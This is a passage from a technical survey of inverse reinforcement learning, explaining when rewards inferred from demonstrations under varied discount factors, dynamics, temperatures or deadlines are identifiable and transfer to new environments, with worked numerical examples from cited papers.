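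The reward was never identifiable, however many agents were used. Each additional agent up to the fourth reduced the ambiguity, and further agents made no difference. Four agents were also enough for the reward to transfer. The recovered reward was visibly different from the true one, but it produced the same policy under a wind distribution that none of the four had faced.

Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions. This can be checked if the wind recorded in the state is the one that pushes the agent on its next move. Suppose a change to the reward is shaping for every agent. As in the gridworld with two noise levels, the agents' potentials can then differ only by constants, so they can all share one potential Φ, which depends on the cell and the wind. When the wind distribution changes, the average of Φ over the winds must shift by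 the same amount in every cell. Four probabilities that add up to 1 have three degrees of freedom, so four distributions account for every possible one if the last three differ from the first in independent ways. A reward change that four such agents do not reveal is therefore harmless under any wind distribution. A potential that depends only on the cell also stays hidden, because a given wind moves all the agents in the same way, so the wind is not the only source of ambiguity.

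Their other test uses a standard model of corporate investment. A firm's state consists of its capital and its productivity, each with 20 possible values, and its action is how much to invest. Investment determines future capital, while productivity changes randomly and independently of investment. The two observed firms differ only in the standard deviation of their productivity shocks, which is 0.02 for one and 0.04 for the other.

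The matrix has 800 columns and rank 552, but identification requires rank 799. This leaves 248 independent changes to the reward that neither firm's behaviour reveals. Bonuses tied to productivity explain only 20 of these, including the constant. Others come from potentials that depend on capital alone, because capital responds to investment in the same way in both firms. Yet the transfer condition holds for a third firm with a standard deviation of 0.6, 15 times that of the more volatile source, and the recovered reward correctly predicts how that firm invests. Knowing which features the reward depends on would identify it completely in this model.

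These tests are favourable to transfer because the new environments change only the distribution of an exogenous variable, which remains exogenous. The investment result does not imply that the same reward would predict how much a firm would spend on research to raise its own productivity.

### When the recovered reward is only approximately right

The rank conditions are either met or not, and they assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly a satisfied condition can mislead when the policies are known only approximately.

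Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the agent lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is small. The two environments pass the rank test for any β > 0.

Suppose the observer recovers the reward with its sign reversed, so that state 1 has a reward of −1. This fits the first agent's behaviour perfectly, because that agent has no influence over where it goes. It also almost fits the second agent's behaviour. With β = 0.01, that agent takes the special action 49.8 per cent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 per cent under the reversed one. The observer would need to see the choice about 50,000 times before that difference reached two standard errors.

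In a third environment, an agent in state 0 can stay there or move permanently to state 1. Under the true reward, it moves with probability 79 per cent at each step, but an agent trained on the reversed reward moves only 4 per cent of the time. The mistake costs 4.81 out of a best possible value of about 16.2. (The paper's printed definition places the choice in state 1, but the figure of 4.81 belongs to the version described here.)

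Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how close two environments come to failing the rank test. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of higher dimension. Here, the subspaces are those formed by each environment's shaping terms, which have dimension |S| within the space of all rewards. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used.

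The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank test succeeds. Each source confines the reward to a band around its subspace, with a width that reflects the error in the fit. The smaller θ₂ is, the farther the overlap between the two bands extends. In the example, θ₂ shrinks in proportion to β, and the reversed reward lies far along the overlap.

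Suppose that both observed agents are within ε of optimal under the recovered reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a policy trained on that reward then loses at most

ε / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

in any environment with the same states and actions. The constants η and σ depend on the temperature, the discount factor and the size of the problem. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. When an exogenous variable makes θ₂ zero, the bound says nothing, although the reward may still transfer to particular environments, as it did for the investing firms.

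The bound is too loose to use as a numerical forecast. For the entropy bonus used here, it contains the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/λ), where H = 1/(1 − γ) and R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9, four actions and R = λ, their product alone is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The formula does indicate that transfer gets harder as the temperature λ falls and the agents become more predictable.

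They also prove a bound on the loss when transferring from a single source, which depends on the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. If the dynamics change only slightly, this angle is small, and the loss is also small provided that the recovered reward fits well and the possible rewards are bounded. This does not contradict their earlier theorem, which concerned exact transfer. Villin and colleagues build on this analysis to choose which environment to demonstrate next.

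Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-source result in another windy gridworld, where the wind is fixed in each environment and is not part of the state. One agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Each agent provided between a thousand and a million demonstrations, and the probability that the wind pushed the agents ranged from 0.01 to 1. Raising this probability made the two environments more different and increased θ₂. It also brought the recovered reward closer to the true one and improved the resulting policies in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions swapped.

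## Finite data, wrong assumptions and the choice of environments

The results on two sources assume that the observer knows both policies and both sets of dynamics exactly. In practice, the observer estimates them from limited data and often has to guess the temperature and discount factors too. The harm from these errors depends largely on how different the two sources are.

### Sources that are almost the same

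Two sources can pass the rank test while barely differing. Take the two-state example under Reward 2, where an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses evenly between A and B, and let the second agent's discount factor be γ₂. For both agents, the soft value of A exceeds that of B by the same amount d, and the observer finds d from

(0.9 − γ₂)d = ℓ,

where ℓ is the logarithm of the second agent's odds of going to B. The correct answer is 1. But dividing by 0.9 − γ₂ also magnifies any error in ℓ. Suppose the observer overestimates the probability of going to B by one percentage point in both states, which raises ℓ by about 0.04.

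| γ₂ | True probability of B | Estimate of d (true value 1) | Second-smallest singular value σ | Largest singular value divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 1.10 | 0.326 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 1.40 | 0.076 | 34 |
| 0.89 | 50.2% | 5.0 | 0.0075 | 360 |
| 0.899 | 50.0% | 41 | 0.00074 | 3,600 |

With γ₂ = 0.89, the observer concludes that moving from A to B earns 4.5 more than staying, when the true difference is 0.9. Yet this incorrect reward reproduces both agents' behaviour to within one percentage point.

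An observer could have predicted the trouble from the last two columns. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. For the matrix in the rank test, the smallest is always zero, because no data can reveal a constant added to the reward. The second-smallest, σ, corresponds to the change in soft values to which the equations are otherwise least sensitive, and solving the equations magnifies errors in that direction by 1/σ. The ratio in the last column is the most by which a relative error in the data can grow. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so when the discount factors are close, halving the distance between them requires about four times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy.

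Rare actions cause a separate problem, because the equations contain the logarithm of each action's probability. At λ = 1, the garage manager replaces a worn engine 57.4 per cent of the time, overhauls it 34.8 per cent and runs it as it is 7.8 per cent. After 1,000 such decisions, the standard error of the estimated log-probability is 0.03 for replacing the engine and 0.11 for running it as it is. At λ = 0.25, the manager runs a worn engine as it is only 0.03 per cent of the time. About three in four records of 1,000 decisions would contain no example of this action, so its estimated probability would be zero and the logarithm minus infinity.

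### Estimated dynamics

Errors in the estimated dynamics can make the rank test succeed when it should fail. In the earlier three-state environment, no action changed the probability of landing in state 3, so two discount factors could not identify the reward. If the observer estimates that probability from counts as 0.301 for one action in state 1 and 0.298 for the other, instead of 0.3 for both, the rank rises and the reward looks identifiable.

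Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety. Suppose that every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, which is the most by which a matrix can lengthen a vector of length 1. The true matrix then passes the rank test if the σ computed from the estimates satisfies

σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

The paper calls σ an eigenvalue, but the matrix isn't square, so σ must be a singular value. The matrix has 2|A| blocks, each wrong by at most ε times its discount factor. Together, these errors can change the matrix by at most the right-hand side, and no singular value can change by more than that.

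In the two-state example, the right-hand side is 1.8ε. If the estimated σ is 0.326, as with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the observer can tolerate an ε of up to 0.18. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit on ε is 0.004.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after N samples is no more than

|S| √(log(|S||A|/δ)/(2N)) + 2(|S| + 1) log(|S||A|/δ)/(3N),

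so the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε². For an observer who wants 95 per cent confidence and doesn't know that the moves are deterministic, this means about 360 samples for the first pair of discount factors and about half a million for the second. Passing with this margin establishes only that the true reward is identifiable. The recovered reward may still be inaccurate.

### Choosing where to watch next

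An observer who can choose the environments can avoid ones that are nearly identical. Villin and colleagues consider a robotics laboratory where it is easy to change an object's mass or friction, but each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. In each of n rounds, their learner picks one environment from a fixed list and receives m demonstrations there, each lasting H steps. They assume that the demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a known temperature, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The second assumption is mild in small problems, where using one feature for each state-action pair allows any reward to be represented.

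The learner looks for weights under which an optimal agent would collect, on average, the same features as the demonstrator did. The demonstrations determine these weights more precisely when the optimal soft value curves more sharply as the reward changes. For a single choice between two actions, taken with probabilities p and 1 − p, the curvature with respect to the difference in reward is p(1 − p)/λ. At λ = 1 it is 0.25 when the agent chooses evenly and about 0.01 when the agent takes one action 99 per cent of the time, so each choice in the second case reveals about 25 times less about the reward.

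For longer problems, the curvature in a given direction of reward change is 1/λ times the average squared advantage. The advantage here is how much more of the added reward the agent's chosen actions bring than its average action would, summed along the trajectory. The curvature is zero for a shaping term, which gives no action an advantage over another, and for a reward in a state the agent can't reach. Villin and colleagues call the directions perpendicular to all the undetectable ones the identifiable subspace of the environment. They project each environment's data onto its own subspace, which stops random transitions from pushing the estimate in directions where the data carry no information.

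The curvature depends on the unknown reward, so the learner can't know at first which environments are informative. It begins with a warm-up in which it visits every environment in turn. Afterwards it compares, for each environment P, the curvature there with the total curvature gathered so far. Writing H_P and H_k for the two curvature matrices, the information gain is

g(P) = the largest value of (uᵀH_P u)/(uᵀH_k u) over identifiable directions u,

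and the learner goes where the gain is greatest. If the past rounds have gathered 50 units of information about one direction and 0.2 about another, an environment that adds 1 unit about the second beats one that adds 5 about the first.

The same quantity limits the harm from errors. Once the warm-up is complete, the loss from using the estimated reward in environment P is at most g(P) times the squared radius of the confidence region around the estimate. Villin and colleagues deduce that, after n rounds, the loss in the worst environment on the list is of order

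d*d_U/(nm),

up to logarithms. Here d_U is the number of identifiable directions across the whole list, and d* is a related quantity that allows for noise in the demonstrations. The loss shrinks as 1/n because it is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the reward, and that error shrinks as 1/√n. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For a learner that keeps visiting the environments in turn, their analysis guarantees only a loss of order d*|P|/(nm), where |P| is the number of environments.

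For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term for reward directions that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations from the listed environments do not reduce this term. For example, a preference for sunshine is one such direction if the agent can affect the weather in the new environment but not in any listed one.

### From the guarantee to the experiments

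Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner had a list of 10 environments and received one demonstration in each of 100 rounds. When the environments were equivalent, choosing among them brought no benefit. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after training on two more varied kinds of list. In a uniformly diverse list, every pair of environments differs by a similar amount, while an arbitrarily diverse list mixes near-duplicates with outliers.

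| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active choice helped most on the arbitrarily diverse lists. The last two rows show that a reward inferred from one environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the behaviour.

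Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a set of 100 mazes with three rewarding goals. It needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100, which is the basis for the claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The learner often picked mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. When such a maze is open, the demonstrator wanders without favouring any cell, which shows that all the ordinary cells have the same reward.

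The theorem does not explain these results. The fivefold saving came from the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee does not cover. With a warm-up of a third of the budget, the learner needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Even that warm-up is far shorter than the theorem requires. With 100 steps per demonstration and one demonstration per round, the condition that ends the warm-up cannot hold before roughly round 800,000, and the experiments stopped at round 100. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the required warm-up is conservative and suggest that active choice may do well without it because it naturally begins with environments that provide new information.

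The "environment design" in the table is an earlier method from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022). According to Villin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier method, it looks for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. It produced more transferable rewards than randomly chosen environments did, but has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations. It also takes a lot of computation, since choosing the environment for round k means solving on the order of k|P| control problems. The newer method instead reuses policies it has already computed while fitting the reward.

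### Solving for the reward and the new policy together

Hao and colleagues study an observer who cannot choose environments. The observer has demonstrations from one source and a fixed record of transitions, not necessarily an expert's, from the new environment. They fix a normalisation of the reward and ask how errors in the source data affect decisions in the new environment.

The obvious method first estimates the reward from the source, then treats that estimate as correct and solves for the new policy. The coupled minimax estimator instead solves both sets of equations at once. It is a minimax method because it searches for value functions that keep the discrepancies in these equations small even under the weighting of states and actions that makes them largest.

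To see the benefit in a one-number example, suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, and the fitting procedure stops early at 9. The two-stage method carries this error of 1 into the reward for the new environment. But substituting 9 into the source equation leaves a discrepancy of 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = 0.1, and dividing this by 1 − 0.9 recovers the missing 1. Solving the equations jointly makes the same correction, to a first approximation. The joint method cannot correct errors in the estimated source dynamics, because they make the source equation itself wrong.

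Their bounds assume that the candidate functions form a finite set that includes the true ones, and that both records cover the relevant states and actions. The bound on the squared error in the new Q-values then shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The bound on the policy's loss is proportional to the error itself, so it shrinks only with the fourth root, and halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

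Hao and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. With 2,500 episodes from the source environment and 25,000 from the new one, the coupled method cut the mean squared error in the soft values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Both methods also fixed in advance the reward for giving no treatment. If that assumption is wrong, more data will make the estimated reward more precise but won't correct it.

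### A wrong temperature

Suppose both agents have temperature λ but the observer uses cλ. The right-hand side of every equation in the two-source system, λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)), becomes c times as large. The equations are linear in the soft values, so multiplying the true values by c solves them. The reward formula then gives

cλ log π₁(a|s) + cv₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s' T1(s'|s,a) cv₁(s') = c r(s,a).

An observer who assumes the temperature is cλ when it is really λ recovers the true reward multiplied by c, again up to a constant. Predictions for new environments remain correct if the observer keeps using cλ, because the policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. The mistake matters if the observer adds something in known units to the reward, such as a fine in dollars, or trains an agent at a different temperature. In the second case, Villin and colleagues show that the extra loss grows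 with the square of the relative error in the temperature when that error is small.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a single entropy-regularised source, the inferred reward is still guaranteed to rank policies correctly if the model of behaviour has the wrong temperature, but not if it has any other mistake. The wrong temperature may even vary with the agent's reward.

Two agents with different temperatures are a more serious matter. Suppose that in the two-state example the true reward is 1 for going to B and 0 for going to A. The agents have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and temperatures of 1 and 2. They go to B 73.1 and 62.2 per cent of the time, which correspond to log-odds of 1 and 0.5. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 for both attributes the difference to patience and solves

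1 + 0.9d = 0.5 + 0.5d,

which gives d = −1.25. The observer concludes that going to B earns 0.125 less than going to A, but that the agent earns 1.25 more at every step it starts from B. The inferred preference between the two destinations has the wrong sign. For a myopic agent with a temperature of 1, the observer predicts a 46.9 per cent chance of going to B, when the true figure is 73.1. All four equations hold exactly, so nothing warns of the mistake.

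The observer can instead treat the ratio of the temperatures as another unknown. Dividing the equations by λ₁ leaves them linear, with λ₂/λ₁ multiplying the known numbers log π₂(a|s). The ratio is identifiable if adding these numbers as a column to the rank-test matrix raises its rank. With three or more actions, there are usually spare equations to determine the ratio. In the example, the only spare equation holds at every ratio, so the observer would need a third source or independent evidence about the temperatures. The common scale stays unknown in any case.

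### Wrong discounting and wrong dynamics

A wrong discount factor distorts the reward more when the sources are similar. Under Reward 2 with γ₂ = 0.5, an observer who believes that γ₂ is 0.55 estimates d as 0.4/0.35 = 1.14 instead of 1. If the true γ₂ is 0.8 and the observer believes it is 0.85, the estimate is 0.1/0.05 = 2. If the observer instead believes it is 0.95, the estimate is −2, because the observer is wrong about which agent is more patient. Treating γ₂ as unknown does not help here, since any value other than 0.9 fits the data with some d.

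Wrong assumptions about the dynamics have similar effects. In the version where the second agent's actions had the opposite effect 20 per cent of the time, an observer who assumes the rate is 10 per cent doubles the estimate of d.

Skalse and Abate prove that with a single source of demonstrations, even small errors in the observer's assumptions can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They measure the distance between rewards from 0 to 1, ignoring differences due to shaping or rescaling. If the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, then for any distance below 0.5, there are true rewards for which the inferred reward can be further away than that. The proof uses shaping terms with very large potentials, which do not affect the demonstrations but leave a large remainder under any other discount factor.

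This argument does not apply to two sources that identify the reward, because their behaviour would reveal the potential. That is why an error of 0.05 did little harm with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Skalse and Abate's parallel theorem about wrong dynamics relies on S'-redistribution, so it requires rewards that depend on the next state.

Another of Skalse and Abate's results does apply to two sources. No continuous model of behaviour guarantees an accurate reward when the observed policy is slightly wrong. The proof uses agents whose rewards are close to zero. At λ = 1, an agent takes one of two actions 50.25 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75 per cent if it is worse by 0.01. A tiny error in the policy is therefore enough to confuse opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate note that such agents are unlikely, and suggest requiring rewards to have a minimum size.

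### Discounting that changes with time

There may be no correct γ. Behavioural experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once the agent has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

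The agent's next choice depends on how it handles the conflict. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and sees the naïve agent's choices has to conclude that it likes buying memberships or going home with one, although it paid 1 for the membership and got no benefit.

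Skalse and Abate analyse noisy versions of all three agents in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. For the naïve and sophisticated agents, demonstrations determine the reward only up to a modified kind of shaping, again with one free number per state. Demonstrations from any one of the three agents generally can't determine how an agent with the same reward but exponential discounting would behave. An observer therefore needs other evidence to learn what a person would choose with more consistent preferences. Skalse and Abate leave open how much less accurate the inferred reward becomes when the observer assumes the wrong form of discounting.

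### Demonstrators who fall short

The entropy bonus allows for random mistakes, but only if the probability of a mistake falls in a precise way as the reward it loses grows. Villin and colleagues show that if the demonstrators instead act as if they had a slightly different reward, for example because they misunderstand the task, the learner's loss includes a term proportional to the demonstrators' own loss, which more demonstrations don't remove.

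*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, not a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the observer keeps those that satisfy all the limits.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, X and Y, whose rewards are not negative and add up to 1. One demonstrator takes X 80 per cent of the time, and their average reward falls short of the better action's reward by at most 0.1. If X is better by x, the shortfall is 0.2x, so x is at most 0.5. If Y is better by y, the shortfall is 0.8y, so y is at most 0.125. A second demonstrator, who takes X 95 per cent of the time and has a shortfall of at most 0.01, lowers these limits to 0.2 for x and about 0.01 for y.

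Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and that this set can approach the one consistent with an optimal demonstrator even if every actual demonstrator is mediocre. They also construct cases where their bound on the error becomes arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy method that sets each demonstrator's temperature based on the same limits has a fixed error.

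But these results hold only if the true reward satisfies the assumed limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes few rewards. Equal rewards for X and Y also satisfy every limit, so the observer still needs another rule to choose among the remaining rewards.

### Two people with different rewards

When the two sources are different people, their rewards may differ too. Suppose the first agent has Reward 2 and the second has Reward 2 plus 0.1 for going to B. The observer, who assumes a common reward, attributes the extra 0.1 in the second agent's log-odds to its discount factor. The estimate of d is then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 if γ₂ = 0.5, 2 if γ₂ = 0.8, and 11 if γ₂ = 0.89. Unlike sampling error, this error does not shrink with more data.

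A difference between the two sources' rewards passes the consistency checks whenever it is the sum of a shaping term for one source and a shaping term for the other. With 10 states, 5 actions and sources that pass the rank test, these differences span 19 of the 50 dimensions in which two rewards can differ, including the harmless addition of a constant. Any other difference makes the equations inconsistent, but a wrong temperature, a wrong discount factor or an error in the dynamics can do the same, so inconsistency alone does not identify the cause.

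## Recovering the reward from one source by adding assumptions

A second source adds equations that the reward must satisfy. An observer with only one source can sometimes replace those equations with an assumption about the reward. With n states, the assumption must determine n − 1 of the free soft values, which leaves only the harmless constant. Identification therefore needs two sources only if the observer is unwilling to rule out any reward beforehand.

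A false assumption leads to a false reward, and often the reward still fits the behaviour perfectly.

### A reward that depends only on the state

Suppose the agent's reward depends on where it is but not on what it does. The reward formula must then give the same number for every action in a state. Writing the formula for an action a and for a reference action a₀, and subtracting, cancels both r(s) and v(s):

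λ(log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ_s' (T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)) v(s').

In matrix form this is λ Δlog π = γ ΔT v, where Δ is the difference between the two actions and only v is unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward fits the policy if and only if these equations have a solution. The reward is then identified up to a constant if and only if the only functions that ΔT sends to zero for every action are constant.

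Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the same condition on the dynamics as for two discount factors. The assumption therefore works in exactly the environments where a second discount factor would, which exclude the courier's.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, suppose the agent goes to B 71.1 per cent of the time from either state. The log-odds of going to B are 0.9 and equal γ(v(B) − v(A)), so the soft value of B is 1 higher than that of A. The reward formula gives −0.241 at B and −1.241 at A, so the reward is also 1 higher at B.

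The observer can also use the equations to test the assumption. If the agent went to B 71.1 per cent of the time from A but 60 per cent of the time from B, no single gap in soft value could explain both figures, and the observer would have to give up the assumption. For such cases Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which in a certain sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

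The test misses some violations. Under Reward 2, which gives 0.9 for moving to B and −1 for moving back, the agent chooses evenly in both states. A constant reward would produce the same behaviour, so the observer concludes that the agent is indifferent between A and B. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the observer would then predict a 50 per cent chance of going to B, but the true chance is 59.9 per cent.

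### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known algorithm that uses this assumption comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and a classifier to tell their transitions apart. Kang sets out how it works. The classifier gives each transition from s to s' a score

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

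where g and h are neural networks. The first is meant to learn the reward and the second the soft value, which enters as a shaping term. The classifier's estimate of the probability that the transition came from the demonstrator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the policy in training. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It adjusts g and h to improve the classification, then adjusts the policy to maximise the total score plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the demonstrator's and the classifier can do no better than guess. D is then one half for every transition, so f equals log π(a|s).

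For a state-only reward and deterministic dynamics, the true reward and soft value satisfy the same equation:

log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

It remains to check whether g and h could satisfy it in another way. Let Δ(s) = h(s) − V(s). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

g(s) − r(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0.

If two actions lead from s to different states, Δ must have the same value at both, because nothing else in the equation depends on the action. Such states are linked, as in the test for two discount factors. If chains of these links connect all the states, Δ is a constant c, and g equals the true reward plus (1 − γ)c.

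Kang stresses that, even after perfect training, the classifier has learned only log π(a|s), which could have been estimated by counting actions in each state. The restriction on g identifies the reward. If g may also depend on the action, any h fits the classifier equally well, because g can be adjusted to compensate.

Random dynamics cause a separate problem because the score depends on the next state, while log π(a|s) does not. In general, no g and h of this form can make them equal for every transition. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan and colleagues that replaces h(s') with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. This removes the mismatch, but the reward is still identified only if the dynamics meet the condition on ΔT.

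Fu, Luo and Levine called dynamics "decomposable" when chains of links join all the states. Cao and colleagues object that this definition leaves the role of the actions unclear and is too weak on some readings. For example, if two outcomes of the same action can form a link, then all the states are linked in an environment whose only action can lead to any state. But the agent has no choice in that environment, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward.

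Requiring different actions does not fully fix the condition. In the earlier three-state environment, no action affects the probability of landing in state 3. Each of the two actions can lead from state 1 to any state, so all three states are linked. But with γ = 0.9, raising the reward by 0.55 in state 3 and lowering it by 0.27 in state 1 and 0.18 in state 2 leaves the policy unchanged.

In the corrected theorem, links between all the states are necessary and sufficient when the dynamics are deterministic, or when they are random and every state has enough independent actions. These are the same two cases as for two discount factors. Cao and colleagues also rename the property "reward-decomposable". They find the old name unfortunate because the property rules out splitting up the states in the way that separates the courier's shops from the warehouses.

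### A constant reward and a known end

A task with a deadline gives the observer another way to identify the reward. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent acts for a known number of steps, its reward stays the same throughout, and it receives no extra reward at the end. Their result covers deterministic dynamics, and Cao and colleagues extend it to random dynamics and any known final payoff.

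The assumption helps because the agent's horizon shrinks as the deadline approaches. With one step left, the agent has no future to consider, so it behaves like the myopic agent with γ = 0. With two steps left, it looks one step ahead. Its policy at each stage is a different function of the same reward, so the observer can compare these policies as if they came from different agents.

In the two-state example, an agent with Reward 1 chooses evenly at every step. An agent with Reward 2 and γ = 0.9 also chooses evenly until its last step, when it goes to B 71.1 per cent of the time because no later step can offset the gain from going there.

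A three-state example from Cao and colleagues shows that a deadline can make the reward identifiable when two discount factors cannot. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it can only go to A, and from C it can only go to B. The agent has a choice only at A, so if the task never ends, its policy gives one number per discount factor. The reward has four entries, one for each move, and the two numbers from two discount factors are not enough to determine the three differences between them.

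Now suppose the task ends, with γ = 1 and λ = 1. The reward is 1 for going from A to B, 0 for going from A to C, 0 for leaving B and 2 for leaving C. The soft value of being at A with one step left is then V₁(A) = log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31.

| Steps left at A | Log-odds of choosing B over C | Value | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r(A→B) − r(A→C) | 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | r(A→B) + r(B) − r(A→C) − r(C) | −1 | 26.9% |
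| 3 | r(A→B) + V₁(A) − r(A→C) − r(C) | 0.31 | 57.8% |

The reward for leaving B does not appear in the last row because, with three steps left, the agent leaves B once whichever way it goes.

The observer learns from the first row that going to B earns 1 more than going to C. The second row then shows that leaving C earns 2 more than leaving B. The third row implies that V₁(A) is 0.69 less than the reward for leaving C. The first row also implies that V₁(A) is 1.31 more than the reward for going from A to C, so leaving C earns 2 more than going from A to C. This determines all four rewards up to a constant.

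The general proof compares whole routes. For any sequence of actions, the soft value at the start equals a known number plus a weighted sum of the states' soft values with one step left, where each state's weight is the number of times the route visits it. All sequences must give the same starting value, so every pair gives an equation. In the example, Cao and colleagues use routes that pass through seven states. The route A, C, B, A, C, B, A visits the three states 3, 2 and 2 times, and two other routes have counts of 3, 3, 1 and 4, 3, 0. These three sets of counts are linearly independent, so they determine the soft values up to a constant. Their general bound on the number of steps also gives seven here, although five would be enough.

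There must also be some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. The courier fails this requirement because the number of steps taken determines whether the next stop is a shop or a warehouse. d + 1 steps are enough if the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state, and it can reach every other state within d steps.

Recovering the true reward depends heavily on the assumption about the final payoff. Consider an agent with Reward 1 that receives a final payoff of 1 for finishing at B. It chooses evenly until the last step, when the discounted payoff makes it go to B 71.1 per cent of the time. An agent with Reward 2 and no final payoff behaves in exactly the same way. An observer who wrongly assumes there is no final payoff will therefore recover Reward 2, and no number of repetitions will reveal the error.

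The data must also include the steps near the deadline. Far from the end of a long, discounted task, the policy barely changes from step to step, so a record that stops early provides little more information than a single source. The observer also needs many repetitions of the task, because each one passes through each stage only once.

### A reward built from known features

Economists usually assume that the reward has a known form with a few unknown parameters. In the simplest case, it is a weighted sum of d features, such as fares and repair bills, and only the weights are unknown. Rawat and Rust state the usual requirement that the reward have fewer parameters than the policy has free probabilities, which number |S|(|A| − 1).

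That count is not enough. Suppose the only feature in the two-state example is Reward 2, multiplied by an unknown weight. There is one parameter and the policy has two free probabilities, but the agent chooses evenly whatever the weight is. One source identifies the weights when no weighted combination of the features is a shaping term. A combination that adds up to a constant is the usual harmless exception.

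Rolland and colleagues apply the idea to their model of corporate investment, using two firms rather than one. Without features, the two firms' behaviour did not identify the reward. The reward in this model is the sum of a firm's sales and its capital after depreciation, minus its investment. An observer who knows these three features needs to find only their weights, whose true values are 1, 1 and −1.

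The test matrix now has 803 columns, one for each firm's soft value in each of the 400 states and one for each of the three features. Its rank is also 803, so the observer recovers the weights exactly. The observer can even determine the reward's additive constant, because no combination of the three features is constant.

This result is less secure than the rank suggests. In the model's equations, next year's capital is the sum of the second and third features, (1 − δ)k and ak, where k is present capital, δ the rate of depreciation and a the rate of investment. The difference between present capital and γ times next year's capital is a shaping term for both firms, since capital follows the same rule in both. But this difference equals

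(1/(1 − δ) − γ) × (1 − δ)k − γ × ak,

which is itself a combination of the two features. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would therefore produce the same investment as 1, 1 and −1. In the first case investment costs the firm more, but the capital it creates is also worth more to it.

The full rank presumably arises because the computer model allows only 20 levels of capital, so the equation for next year's capital no longer holds exactly. If so, the exact recovery is due more to this grid than to the features. Observing two firms with different discount factors would separate the two sets of weights even if the equation held exactly.

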